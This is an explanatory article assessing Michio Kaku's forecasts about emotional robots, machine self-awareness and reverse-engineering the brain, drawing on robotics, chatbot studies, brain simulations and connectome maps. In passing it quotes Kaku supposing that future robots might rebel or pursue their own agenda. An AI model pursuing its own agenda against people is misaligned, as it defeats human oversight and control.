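# Michio Kaku's midcentury forecasts of emotional robots and brain reverse-engineering

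## What did Kaku forecast for 2030 to 2070, and on what grounds?

Michio Kaku is a professor of theoretical physics at the City University of New York and a cofounder of string field theory, a mathematical treatment of the idea that the smallest constituents of matter are vibrating strings. The public knows him mainly for his bestselling popular science books and his radio and television programmes. In *Physics of the Future*, which Doubleday published on 15 March 2011, he forecast how science will change daily life by 2100. He expected that by the middle of the century robots would display emotions and prompt people to respond to them, and scientists would reverse-engineer the human brain, working out how it functions by mapping its parts and simulating them. He gave later or vaguer dates for self-aware machines, robot bodies that people control from a distance, and computers that obey thoughts.

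Kaku examined eight subjects, including computers, artificial intelligence, medicine and energy, across three periods. Air University's *Physics of the Future*, a favourable review by the analyst Vernon Carr, lists these as the near future up to 2030, midcentury from 2030 to 2070, and the far future from 2070 to 2100. The midcentury period has not begun, and a forecast for it could come true as late as 2069 and still be on time.

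### How Kaku made his forecasts

Kaku took the novelist Jules Verne as his model. In 1863 Verne wrote *Paris in the Twentieth Century*, which depicted the city in 1960 with glass skyscrapers, petrol-driven cars, fax machines and a communications network much like the internet. Verne was not a scientist, and Kaku attributed his accuracy to his habit of seeking out scientists and asking what they expected. Kaku set out to do the same on a larger scale.

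In the introduction, Kaku gives five reasons to trust his forecasts. He interviewed more than 300 scientists. Everything he describes is consistent with the known laws of physics. The laws of gravity, electromagnetism and the strong and weak nuclear forces are largely settled, and he expects no major change in them. Prototypes of all the technologies already exist. Finally, he is an insider who has seen the work first-hand.

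He emphasised the prototypes most when he promoted the book. "I'm not making anything up," he told The Christian Science Monitor in *Is this sci fi*, an interview from April 2011. His examples were a brain chip that let paralysed people write emails and a toy helmet that moved objects in response to brain signals. He said in Democracy Now!'s *Dr. Michio Kaku on "Physics of the Future"* that same month that every technology he wrote about had a prototype.

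These grounds support some of the forecasts much better than others. Physics can show that a machine is impossible, but no law of physics rules out a robot that seems sad or determines the decade in which one will go on sale. A prototype is better evidence because it shows that at least a crude version works, though it still leaves the date open. Kaku went beyond his own rule when he discussed self-aware machines, because no prototype of one existed in 2011. By his own account, the best robots at that time had the intelligence of a cockroach.

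Kaku argued for relying on working scientists because they know what already works in the laboratory. He pointed out that most people who write about the future are historians, sociologists or science fiction writers with no direct knowledge of the science, and that they usually underestimate how fast it moves. But he thought scientists tend to overlook what he called the Cave Man Principle, that human wants have changed little since prehistory and usually prevail when a new technology conflicts with them. In his view, offices kept using paper after computers arrived because people like to have something solid in their hands.

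### The forecasts and their dates

| Forecast | Date Kaku attached to it |
|---|---|
| Robots that display emotions | By midcentury |
| Reverse-engineering of the human brain | By midcentury |
| Direct mental control of computers | By the end of this century |
| Surrogates: robot bodies that a distant person controls and senses through | "In the future" |
| Self-aware machines, which recognise themselves as distinct from others and from their surroundings | No date of their own |
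| Robots with human-level intelligence | Near the end of the century |

Popular summaries often place all six of these forecasts in midcentury, which is wrong for four of them. Other summaries supply dates that Kaku never gave. Boys Who Cried AI's *Michio Kaku*, an entry in an anonymous online archive of failed predictions, attributes to him a forecast of robots as intelligent as a mouse by 2020 and as a dog by 2030, and counts the first as a failure. His chapter on AI contains neither date. Noguera's *Reading Notes, 9/9* more carefully separates the periods, placing emotional robots in midcentury and generally intelligent, conscious machines in the far future.

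Kaku could point to working examples of emotional robots, such as Kismet, a robot head built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that changed its facial expression in response to people. He described two ways to reverse-engineer the brain. Researchers could use a supercomputer to simulate its neurons (nerve cells, which carry electrical signals) and synapses (the junctions through which neurons pass signals to one another), as the Swiss project Blue Brain was trying to do. Or they could take a brain apart physically and trace how each neuron connects to the rest.

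### From cockroach to human

Kaku compared the intelligence of robots to that of animals. He put the robots of 2011 at the level of a cockroach and predicted that over the following decades they would reach the level of a mouse, then a dog, then a monkey, and near the end of the century a human. He told the Monitor that around 2100 people would have to put chips in all their robots "to make sure they don't rebel".

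He named two obstacles to this progress. One was pattern recognition, or interpreting sensory input. A robot's camera may be sharper than a human eye, but the robot receives a mass of lines and dots and has trouble recognizing them as a chair. The other was common sense. Robots lack basic knowledge, such as the fact that water is wet or that a string can pull but not push. He said programmers could write such facts in as rules, but there are hundreds of millions of them.

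That estimate rests on a particular view of how machines acquire knowledge. A rule-based program follows instructions that people wrote in advance, so people must supply every fact it uses about water or string. A neural network instead learns from examples. It consists of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength, and it adjusts those strengths until its outputs improve.

At New York University, Kaku visited Yann LeCun, one of the researchers who developed modern neural networks, and watched a learning robot called LAGR ("learning applied to ground robots"). It was about the size of a small golf cart and judged distance with a pair of cameras. The researchers took it to a park and set obstacles in its way. LAGR had hardly any stored images of objects. It mapped whatever it ran into, refined the map on each pass, and got better at the course every time. Kaku liked the researchers'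 enthusiasm, but a cockroach can also learn to walk around things, so he mostly thought about how far they had to go.

So Kaku knew that machines could learn, but he still expected software to hold them back. Hardware was easier to improve. Under Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles about every 18 months, power increases roughly a hundredfold in ten years, and a manufacturer who wants still more can add more chips. Software follows no such rule, because a person has to write it line by line, and more chips do not make that person think faster. "The mind cannot be mass-produced," he told Democracy Now!, where he also listed software, science, books and films among the things that machines cannot do.

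This part of his reasoning now looks the most dated. Large language models, which did not exist in 2011, are neural networks that can converse, reason and write code. They learn facts such as "strings pull" from the large amounts of text they are trained on, so developers don't have to type them in. Kaku treated software as the slow step because he assumed that only humans could write it, which is no longer true.

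In a later interview, Nautilus' *Michio Kaku Explains Consciousness for You*, Kaku still compared robots to cockroaches and reptiles and said they have no emotions. In the World Economic Forum's *Physicist Michio Kaku has some powerful predictions for the future* (2018), he said robots with artificial superintelligence were another hundred years away. Taken literally, that means about 2118, well past the end of the period his book covers.

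### Roadblocks to the singularity

The ladder also served as an answer to more excited forecasters. The singularity is the supposed moment when machines overtake human intelligence and begin to improve themselves at a runaway pace. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, its best-known advocate, expected machines to match humans by 2029. Kaku replied with six "roadblocks":

- Moore's law would slow down and perhaps stop soon after 2020, as transistors approached the size of atoms.
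- Speed is not intelligence. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could do nothing except play chess.
- Nobody had shown that a robot can build a copy of itself that is cleverer than the original.
- Software improves in fits and starts, because it depends on human ideas.
- The cost and size of the effort to reverse-engineer the brain would delay it until the middle of the century, and making sense of the data could take decades more.
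- Machines would not become conscious all at once. They would move up a scale by degrees, which would give people time to prepare.

The fifth of these is hard to reconcile with the table. Kaku put the reverse-engineering of the brain in midcentury, yet here he allowed that a full understanding might not come until late in the century. The two statements are consistent only if "by midcentury" refers to the map and the simulation, and not to knowing how the brain works. Kaku never quite said which of the two he promised, so anyone scoring the forecast has to decide.

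### Gershenfeld's objection

Reviewers disagreed about the method. Foresight Institute's *Physicist and television host sees future for nanotechnology and AI* excerpts a review by the law professor Glenn Harlan Reynolds, who called the book a wide-ranging tour and took its core message to be "Embrace the machine." Carr's only complaint was that Kaku was too optimistic and did not always fully explore the dangers.

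Neil Gershenfeld, an MIT physicist whom Kaku thanks in the book, was more critical. In his *Physics Today* review, also titled *Physics of the Future*, Gershenfeld (2011) found the premise appealing but called the result "a kind of future by committee". He thought much of it could have come from a pile of old popular science magazines. Some of it had already happened, such as real-time spoken translation, which an app offered in 2011. He also found plain errors of physics, such as a magnetically levitating car that rarely needs fuel because almost no friction slows it down, even though air resistance would.

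Two of Gershenfeld's criticisms concern Kaku's method. The first is that relying on interviews leaves gaps, which depend on who was interviewed. Kaku described one kind of electronic paper but left out the kind that e-book readers used, and he discussed the goal of creating life without mentioning that researchers had already synthesised a self-replicating bacterial cell. Gershenfeld also accused Kaku of "uncritical reporting" of what promoters hoped their technologies would do. His example was a contact lens that would show the internet. The eye can't focus on a screen resting on it unless the lens can control the angle or phase of its light, and Kaku passed over this problem. In the spring of 2011, Kaku was telling interviewers that such lenses were perhaps 10 to 15 years away.

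Kaku's defence of insiders does not fully answer this criticism. Someone who builds a device knows better than any historian what it can do today, but often needs funding and has reasons to be hopeful about the schedule. Gershenfeld wanted a few calculations and some use of data to guide forecasting. Both would have improved the animal ladder, because Kaku gave no way to measure whether a robot had reached the level of a mouse.

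Kaku was nonetheless less credulous in the chapter on AI than in the passage on the contact lens. He argued with Kurzweil at length and watched LeCun's robot with some detachment. None of Gershenfeld's examples concerns emotional robots or the brain, but his criticism applies most to the forecast of reverse-engineering the brain, because Kaku relied there on scientists who ran very large projects and had announced very ambitious goals for them.

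## Do robots have the emotions and self-awareness he described?

Kaku (2011) predicted that by midcentury robots would be roughly as intelligent as a dog or cat. They would bond with an owner as a pet does and obey perhaps hundreds of programmed commands, but they would not understand colloquial English or serve as confidants. They would feel nothing, and their displays of emotion would be meant to draw a response from people.

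Robots of this kind already existed when he wrote, and companies have sold many more since. He was wrong about language, because millions of people now talk to machines in everyday English, often about their private lives. No robot can move around an unfamiliar garden as well as a cat.

### Why Kaku thought robots would need emotions

Kaku thought an intelligent machine would need emotions, whereas science fiction tends to treat them as the last thing a robot acquires. His main evidence came from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied people with damage to the connections between the parts of the brain that reason and the parts that produce emotion. These patients still did well on intelligence tests but could not make ordinary decisions. One spent most of half an hour weighing two dates for his next appointment, then accepted at once when Damasio picked one for him.

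Kaku argues that emotions attach a value to each option. Without them, a shopper would find everything equally worth buying and be unable to choose. A robot with many possible actions and no sense of which ones matter would have the same problem, so its designers might have to build emotions in.

Damasio's patients show that the human brain relies on emotion to choose. A machine also needs some way to rank its options, but it can use numerical scores. Deep Blue gave each chess position a score and played the move that led to the best one, and nobody supposes that it felt anything. The argument therefore supports giving robots something that serves the same function as emotion. It gives no reason to think that they would feel anything, which Kaku did not claim, or that they would need a face to show it.

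Kaku also relied on an older model of the brain as three layers: a reptilian core for basic functions, a limbic system for emotion and social life, and a cortex for reasoning. The neuroscientist Paul MacLean, who originated the model, believed that each layer was a semi-independent brain with its own intelligence and memory. Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain* rejects this model. The basal ganglia, which MacLean assigned to the reptilian layer, were present in the earliest jawed fish, long before reptiles existed. *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen, 2020) says that neurobiologists long ago gave up the idea that evolution added new brain structures on top of old ones, although introductory textbooks still teach it.

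The point about Damasio's patients doesn't depend on the layers. Kaku's animal ladder is harder to defend, because it rests on much the same assumption, that minds form a single line in which each new animal keeps the abilities of the last and adds more.

### From Kismet to robot pets

The roboticist Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet, Kaku's main example of an emotional robot, in the late 1990s. It had large eyes, movable ears and red lips. Its software used cameras to look for faces, bright toys and movement, and a microphone to sort tones of voice into a few types, such as praise, scolding and soothing.

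Breazeal gave Kismet three drives, for company, stimulation and rest. Each was a number that drifted away from its target unless something brought it back, and too much of a thing was as bad as too little. The software combined the drives with what Kismet saw and heard to calculate three more numbers: how aroused the robot was, how good or bad its situation was, and how open it was to being approached. These determined the position of its ears, eyebrows, eyelids and lips. If somebody waved a toy too close to it, arousal went up, the situation became "bad", and Kismet pulled back with an unhappy face. Most people then moved the toy away, which brought the drive back towards its target, so Kismet regulated itself partly by getting people to change what they were doing.

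Commercial versions have had mixed success. Breazeal founded a company to sell Jibo, a talking tabletop robot for the home. Jibo reached customers in 2017, but the business had failed by the end of 2018. Sony launched its robot dog AIBO in 1999, discontinued it in 2006 and later stopped repairing it, after which some Japanese owners held Buddhist funerals for their broken dogs. In 2018 Sony released a new internet-connected version whose behaviour changes depending on how its owner treats it. Other robot pets include Paro, a furry seal that care homes use with dementia patients, Lovot, a wheeled robot that asks for hugs, and Casio's Moflin, a small ball of fur that went on sale in 2024.

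These products closely match the forecast and arrived well before 2030. The match is less impressive because AIBO was already twelve years old when the book came out. The funerals show that some owners become deeply attached to a machine with very simple behaviour, but they are little evidence of how common this is or whether it is good for the owners.

### People confide in chatbots

Kaku did not expect midcentury robots to be confidants, but chatbots took on that role within about a decade. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites several figures on their popularity. Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, was handling 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth of Google Search's volume. A Reddit community for AI companions had 2.3 million members, and people spent about four times as long with companion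 chatbots as with professional ones such as ChatGPT. These figures measure traffic, so they don't distinguish people who confide in a chatbot from people playing a game with it.

A chatbot can have the effect Kaku expected of emotional robots, even without a body. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research on the companion chatbot Replika, in which emotionally dependent users often believed it had needs and feelings they had to look after.

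The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, ran one of the larger controlled studies of how such conversations affect people. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot: text, a neutral voice, or an "engaging" voice with more expressive intonation and more emotional replies. They also assigned each person one of three kinds of conversation: personal, non-personal, or anything the participant liked. In a typical personal prompt, the participant asked the chatbot to help them reflect on what they were most grateful for.

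People spent the most time with the engaging voice, at 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. Among participants who chatted for the same amount of time, both voices were associated with slightly less loneliness and emotional dependence than text. The differences were tiny (0.03 to 0.04 points for loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4) and faded among the heaviest users. People assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot.

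People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end of the study, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so the study can't show whether heavy use made them lonely or growing loneliness made them talk more. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, close to the minimum, so the findings on heavy use rest on a small number of people. Loneliness fell slightly overall during the four weeks, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the fall might have happened anyway because of holidays or the season.

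The experiment gives little support to the hope that emotional machines will cure loneliness or to the fear that a few minutes a day with them will cause it. It does suggest that people talk for longer with a more expressive machine, which matters to companies that make money from attention. But the engaging version differed in what it said as well as in how it sounded, so the longer conversations may not be due to its voice alone.

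### Why language came before the skills of a cat

Kaku put conversation and mathematics at the human level, the last step on his animal ladder. But before any robot had the physical skills of a cat, large language models learned to converse, write software and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

Some roboticists in 2011 would have expected this order. Hans Moravec had observed in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to get computers to do well on intelligence tests and very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Seeing and moving feel effortless to us because those abilities evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while our ancestors had very little time to evolve an ability for algebra.

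Training data is another part of the explanation. People had already written an enormous amount of text, and a model can learn from it without touching anything. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check answers automatically, so a model can practise on millions of problems. Nobody has a comparable record of physical skills, such as how hard to grip a wet glass. Robots have to collect that experience in real time, and they break things while doing so. Engineers can train them in simulation instead, but simulators often model friction and soft materials poorly.

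Kaku expected software to be a bottleneck because people would have to write every line, and he was wrong for a related reason. Engineers write a fairly short program to train a neural network, and most of the network's abilities then come from data and computing power. Adding chips therefore did improve software. A company can also copy a trained model onto as many machines as it can afford, which is close to the mass production of minds that Kaku had ruled out. He had seen LeCun's robot learn from experience, but he did not expect the same approach to work for language.

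Robot vacuum cleaners are common in homes, but general-purpose helpers are still rare. When 1X began taking orders for its home humanoid, NEO, in October 2025, the company planned to have staff remotely guide the robot through chores it had not learned. Factory and warehouse work is easier because the surroundings change less. Kaku discussed one such robot on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in May 2026. According to *World-Renowned Physicist*, an unsigned summary of the episode, the robot sorted packages on a live video stream over four days and recharged itself, but no robot could go to a supermarket and buy eggs. To do that, a robot would have to cope with doors, crowds, rearranged shelves and a fragile box.

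Better AI may not be enough to close the gap. Liu, John and Dahiya (2025) try to predict how close sociable, thinking robots are, and they expect such robots to come from advances in soft electronics, energy storage and manufacturing as well as in AI. Progress in the first three fields depends on materials and factories.

### Tape recorders and beetles

Kaku still ranks robots near the bottom of his scale of animal intelligence. *Today robots possess the intelligence of a beetle*, an excerpt from his later book *The Future of Humanity*, compared them to insects, and he did so again in the May 2026 interview. He reportedly thought that AI would need several decades to become truly creative, and that it would become dangerous at the monkey stage, when it could think for itself and might have its own agenda.

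This rating is harsh but arguable for robot bodies. It makes little sense for AI as a whole, and Kaku has dealt with the discrepancy by playing down what chatbots do. He called them "glorified tape recorders" in an August interview with CNN (2023). According to Kaku, a chatbot takes snippets people have put on the web, splices them together and passes the result off as its own. He added that it can't tell true from false, so a human has to do it. In the 2011 book, he had used the same comparison for Kismet and for ASIMO, Honda's walking robot.

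He was right that chatbots can state falsehoods with confidence. But a tape recorder can only play back what has been recorded, and AI systems have now produced many new proofs. Kaku's position has since changed somewhat. According to Shortform's *World-Renowned Physicist* (2026), another summary of the podcast, he accepts that AI can speed up discovery by finding hidden patterns and new combinations, for example in cancer research, but denies that it can come up with a theory that contradicts existing assumptions. That is a much higher standard than the one he set in 2023, and most human scientists never meet it.

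He has also become less relaxed about the risks. In 2023 he thought public fear of chatbots was misguided. By December 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence* page of his official website described AI as "equal parts threat and opportunity".

### Self-awareness and Kaku's scale of consciousness

To explain what a self-aware machine would be, Kaku divided consciousness into three parts in the 2011 book: sensing and recognising the surroundings, self-awareness, and planning for the future by simulating it. He thought each part could be scored. A hammer gets zero because it senses nothing, and a thermostat gets one because it senses the temperature and acts to change it. His test of self-awareness was whether an animal recognises itself in a mirror. Elephants and dolphins do, while many other animals attack their reflection.

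Kaku thought that self-awareness might be easier to build than the ability to recognise objects. The idea has some merit, since a robot has one body, whose parts its makers know, while chairs come in endless shapes. In a limited sense, self-awareness did come first, before he published. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, then at Cornell University, built a four-legged robot that started without a model of its own shape. It made a movement, measured how its body tilted, and generated several models of itself that could explain the result. It then chose its next movement to test which models were wrong. Once it had a good model, it used it to work out how to walk. When the researchers shortened one of its legs, it revised the model and developed a limp. Computers became good at recognising everyday objects in photographs only some years later, after a major advance in neural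 networks in 2012.

A model of one's own body is only a small part of self-awareness as Kaku defined it. The robot could predict what its legs would do, but it had no representation of other robots.

By contrast, most language models have no body, yet they can explain fluently that they are AI systems and that the user is someone else. This is weak evidence of self-awareness, since developers train them to describe themselves this way and their training text is full of people describing their own minds. A better test would be to change something inside the model in a known way and see whether its description of itself changes to match. If it did so reliably, the model would have some access to its own workings.

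Kaku gave planning a much larger role in his later work. His next book ranked consciousness in levels, from plants at Level 0 to humans at Level III. Cosmos' *The mind of Michio Kaku* quotes his definition of human consciousness as a form that "creates a model of the world and then simulates it in time". He told Nautilus that animals understand space, in some cases better than people, but that nobody can explain the idea of tomorrow to a cat.

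AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on a computer, are a problem for Kaku's own ratings because no single level fits them. They can pursue a plan for hours, and the podcast summary that has Kaku placing robots among the insects also describes agents that search the internet, compare options and make purchases. They are far ahead of any dog or monkey at planning, the ability that is supposed to set humans apart on his scale, but many of them have almost no physical awareness of their surroundings.

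The scale also measures only what a system can do. The Cosmos reviewer wrote that it involves "No airy-fairy philosopher stuff like thoughts and experience and free will." Kismet's unhappy face was a display, but the numbers for its drives and arousal changed how it behaved, which is part of what emotions do in animals. We can't tell from either whether Kismet felt anything, though hardly anyone thinks it did. When a chatbot says it is sad, researchers can study the words and the internal states that produced them, but to determine whether it feels sad they would need an accepted theory of which physical systems have experiences. They don't have one, so Kaku's prediction that midcentury robots will feel nothing may be impossible to check even in 2070.

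## How far has the reverse-engineering of the brain come?

Kaku's other midcentury forecast is easier to check, because researchers can count neurons and connections and measure computing power. In his most precise statement of it, Kaku (2011) said that by the middle of the century we should have crude maps of the human brain's wiring and enough computing power to simulate a brain, but that full understanding would come later.

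Computers are almost powerful enough to simulate the human brain, at least with very simplified neurons. Brain mapping has gone faster than one of Kaku's experts predicted, but the fruit fly is still the largest animal with a complete brain map.

### Building a piece of rat cortex

Kaku's main example of simulation was Blue Brain, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram founded in 2005 at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. Markram had spent years recording from pairs of connected neurons. *Out of the Blue* (Lehrer, 2008) reports that he found that delaying a neuron's signal by a few milliseconds disrupted the whole sequence that followed, and that he could not make sense of even two connected cells. He decided to learn how the brain works by building one, with as much biological detail as he could get.

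He began with a neocortical column, a cylinder of cortex about two millimetres tall. His team took thin slices of living tissue from two-week-old rats, touched glass pipettes to individual neurons, injected current and recorded how each cell responded. They stained the cells and traced their branches. They used these data to build digital neurons, each a tree of short compartments. Every compartment had its own ion channels, the pores through which charged atoms cross the cell's membrane and produce its electrical signals. The researchers adjusted the channels until the digital cell fired like the real one.

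They then filled a virtual column with these cells at the densities found in real tissue. They had no map of which neurons connected, so they had to infer the wiring. Wherever an outgoing branch of one neuron passed close to a receiving branch of another, the software marked a possible synapse. It then deleted most of these until their density matched that of real cortex. A supercomputer calculated the voltage in every compartment, repeating the calculation for each fraction of a millisecond of simulated time.

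Kaku said the column had 10,000 neurons and 100 million connections. The column that Markram and his colleagues described in full in the journal *Cell* in 2015 has about 31,000 neurons. They form about 8 million connected pairs with 37 million synapses between them, because two connected neurons usually touch at several points.

The inferred wiring is the weakest part of the method. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, point out that real circuits may follow rules that have little to do with which branches are close together. They also note that quite different settings can produce similar activity, so a simulated column may fire like living tissue without working the same way.

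### IBM's cat-scale simulation

Dharmendra Modha, who led a rival group at IBM, cared more about size. The US defence research agency DARPA had given his laboratory $4.9 million for a project on the brain's computational abilities, according to Scientific American's *The ultimate hack*. Each of his simulated neurons was a single point without branches, described by a few numbers, including a voltage that rose or fell as signals arrived. When the voltage crossed a threshold, the neuron fired and reset. This takes far less computation than simulating hundreds of compartments.

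Modha (2009) announced the largest run on 18 November 2009 in *The Cat is Out of the Bag and BlueMatter*. Kaku wrote that it had 1.6 billion neurons and 9 trillion connections and ran at 1/600 of the brain's speed. The conference paper gives 1.62 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, which is more than a cat's cortex has. It reports a slowdown of about 643 times per hertz of average firing rate, so a more active network would have run more slowly.

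The work won a Gordon Bell prize, an award for supercomputing. Five days after the announcement, Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer, calling the work a hoax. eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* quotes him as saying it was "not even close to an ant's brain in complexity". IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reported that the quarrel cast doubt on brain simulation as a whole.

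Markram was right that matching a cat's number of neurons is not enough to reproduce its brain. But he was making bold claims too. In a lecture earlier that year, he had promised a simulated human brain within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. His team had modelled a tiny piece of rat cortex and guessed its wiring.

### The Human Brain Project

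Markram told Kaku that the main obstacle was money. Discover's *The Man Who Builds Brains* describes Markram's bid soon afterward for a European grant of 1 billion euros over ten years. He won, and the Human Brain Project began in 2013, the same year President Obama announced the American BRAIN Initiative.

Kaku had expected cost to hold back the reverse-engineering of the brain, but it moved faster than he predicted. He wrote in The Scientist's *Future Minded* that the United States and the European Union had together committed over a billion dollars "to reveal every neural pathway of the human brain". The American programme began by developing better tools for recording brain activity, and the European one focused on simulation and computing, so neither was really set up to map every pathway.

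In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter threatening to boycott the Human Brain Project. They objected to how Markram and his colleagues ran it and to a plan that removed research on cognition. After a mediator reviewed the complaints, the project replaced its leadership in 2015 and moved towards brain atlases, software and shared computing. It closed in 2023 after spending about 600 million euros. Its online research service, EBRAINS, is still running.

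Blue Brain, which the Swiss government mostly funded, continued separately until December 2024. Its last big model had 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses, and covered only part of a rat's cortex. Markram's non-profit Open Brain Institute has since taken over the models and software.

Markram's ten years ended in 2019 with no simulated human brain close to completion, which illustrates Gershenfeld's objection to relying on promoters. Even control of the whole billion, which Markram could say he never had, would not have given him the wiring of a human brain, because nobody knew how to measure it.

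Modha moved into hardware. In 2012 his group simulated a network of 530 billion very simple neurons, about 1,500 times slower than real time, and in 2014 it unveiled TrueNorth, a chip with a million electronic neurons that ran on about 70 milliwatts. His next chip, NorthPole (2023), runs ordinary AI networks instead of spiking ones. Those ordinary networks had improved without copying the brain.

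### How much computing power would a human brain need?

Kaku wrote that the human brain has 100 billion neurons, which is 62.5 times as many as the 1.6 billion in Modha's model. The model also ran 600 times slower than a real brain. If the computing power needed grows in proportion to the number of neurons, the book's figures imply that simulating a human brain at full speed would take roughly 62.5 × 600 = 37,500 times as much as Modha used.

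Modha used Dawn, a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory machine with a peak of about 0.5 petaflops, or 500 trillion calculations a second. Multiplying that by 37,500 gives about 19 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). Japan's Fugaku reaches a little over 0.4 exaflops. LineShine, a newer machine in Shenzhen, has 22,680 nodes with a peak of 120.6 teraflops each, for a total of 2.7 exaflops. That is about a seventh of the 19 exaflops needed, and engineers have decades left to close the gap.

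But this calculation counts only the arithmetic, which turns out to be the easy part. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons, the current estimate for a human brain, and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes. They sustained 24.4 petaflops, about 1% of the nodes' theoretical peak, because the processors have to fetch connections scattered across memory and exchange huge numbers of tiny messages, averaging 357 bytes. The team does not report how much slower than real time the model ran. An earlier Chinese simulation, published in 2024, had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses and ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time on 14,012 graphics processors.

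The calculation also doesn't show whether the network resembles anyone's brain. Feng and colleagues divided the brain into about 20,000 blocks and used MRI scans to set the number of neurons in each block and the odds that two blocks connect. The program then used those odds to draw the individual connections at random. It didn't need to store them all, because it could recreate the same connections from a seed number when a neuron fired. This cut memory use to about a fifth in a smaller test. But if a person's memories depend on which neurons connect and how strongly, randomly drawn connections won't contain them. The synapses also never change, so the model can't learn.

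A model with more realistic neurons is much smaller. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (November 2025) describes a simulation of an entire mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, with almost ten million branching neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) reports that simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds.

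The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, roughly 1,600 times as many. By the same reckoning, simulating it in this detail at full speed would take 1,600 × 32, or about 50,000, Fugakus. Neuroscientists do not know how much detail a simulation needs, so the computing power in Kaku's forecast could be nearly here or still thousands of times out of reach. Treating neurons as points might be enough, or the model might have to include individual molecules.

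Even a fast enough machine would not make the model easy to study. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) argues that very large simulations are poorly suited to trying out many settings or fitting a model to a particular person, because each run takes so much computation.

### Mapping the fruit fly

Kaku's other route was to take a brain apart and trace its connections. Researchers treat a dead brain with chemicals that preserve its structure and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, over a thousand times thinner than a human hair. They photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and follows each neuron from one slice to the next. One common method starts from a single pixel and spreads outwards to the pixels that seem to belong to the same cell. People then correct the software's mistakes, such as a branch split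 in two or two neurons merged into one.

Kaku's source was Gerry Rubin of the Janelia research campus in Virginia, who was mapping the fruit fly brain. Rubin expected the job to take about twenty years, until roughly 2031. A consortium led from Princeton University published a map of a whole female fly brain in 2024, about seven years earlier than Rubin had expected.

Better software made most of the difference. In 2018, researchers tracing the first neurons in images of that same brain needed an average of 11.2 hours of human work per neuron. When AI did most of the tracing, that fell to about 19 minutes. Correcting the AI's tracing of the whole brain still took 33 person-years.

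| Map | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, whole nervous system (1986) | 302 | several thousand |
| Female fly, half the brain (2020) | 25,000 | 21 million |
| Female fly, whole brain (2024) | 140,000 | over 50 million |
| Human, about 1 mm³ of cortex (2024) | 16,000 | 150 million |
| Mouse, 1 mm³ of cortex (2025) | 120,000 | 523 million |
| Male fly, brain and nerve cord (2026) | 166,000 | 125 million |

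The male fly map, a project led by Janelia, is the largest so far by number of neurons. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes it as the result of a decade's work. The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes or antennae to the neurons that move the legs and wings. They can also compare the sexes, and have found neurons that have extra branches in the male.

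The maps of two cubic-millimetre samples of mammal cortex, one human and one mouse, are less finished than the fly maps. Software found the cells and synapses, but people had checked only 104 neurons in the human sample when the map was released. In the mouse sample, they had corrected about 1,700 axons, the long outgoing fibres of neurons, by January 2025. The mouse map's great advantage is that the team had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same part of the brain while the animal was alive.

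### From a fly to a human

A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as the male fly's nervous system. The difference in volume is a bigger obstacle, because microscopes must also image all the tissue between the cell bodies. A fly's brain takes up about 0.04 cubic millimetres and a human's about 1.2 million, or 30 million times as much. The human sample in the table is less than a millionth of a brain, and its images fill 1.4 petabytes.

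Zanichelli and colleagues report that the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. Mammal neurons are also larger and harder to trace. Scanning a human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes, and the images would fill at least 2 zettabytes, around 2,000 times as much as those of a mouse brain.

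Costs may keep falling. One promising technique swells the tissue in a gel until the synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. Another makes neurons produce different combinations of proteins, so that software can recognise two separated fragments as parts of the same cell. Several teams are now trying to scale up from one cubic millimetre of mouse brain to ten, which is only 2 or 3% of the whole brain.

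Kaku promised only crude maps, however, and on a generous reading we already have them. MRI scanners can trace the large bundles of fibres that connect regions of a living person's brain, and Feng and colleagues used such data. A consortium of X-ray laboratories in Asia and Australia plans a much finer map of an entire human brain, at a resolution of 0.3 micrometres. It would show where the cells are and where their long fibres go, but not the individual synapses. If the consortium succeeds before 2070, its map will fit Kaku's description well.

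### Why wiring is not enough

Kaku knew that a map would not explain how a brain works, and he gave the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* as an example. Biologists published a diagram of its 302 neurons in 1986, but decades later they still could not use it to predict what the worm would do.

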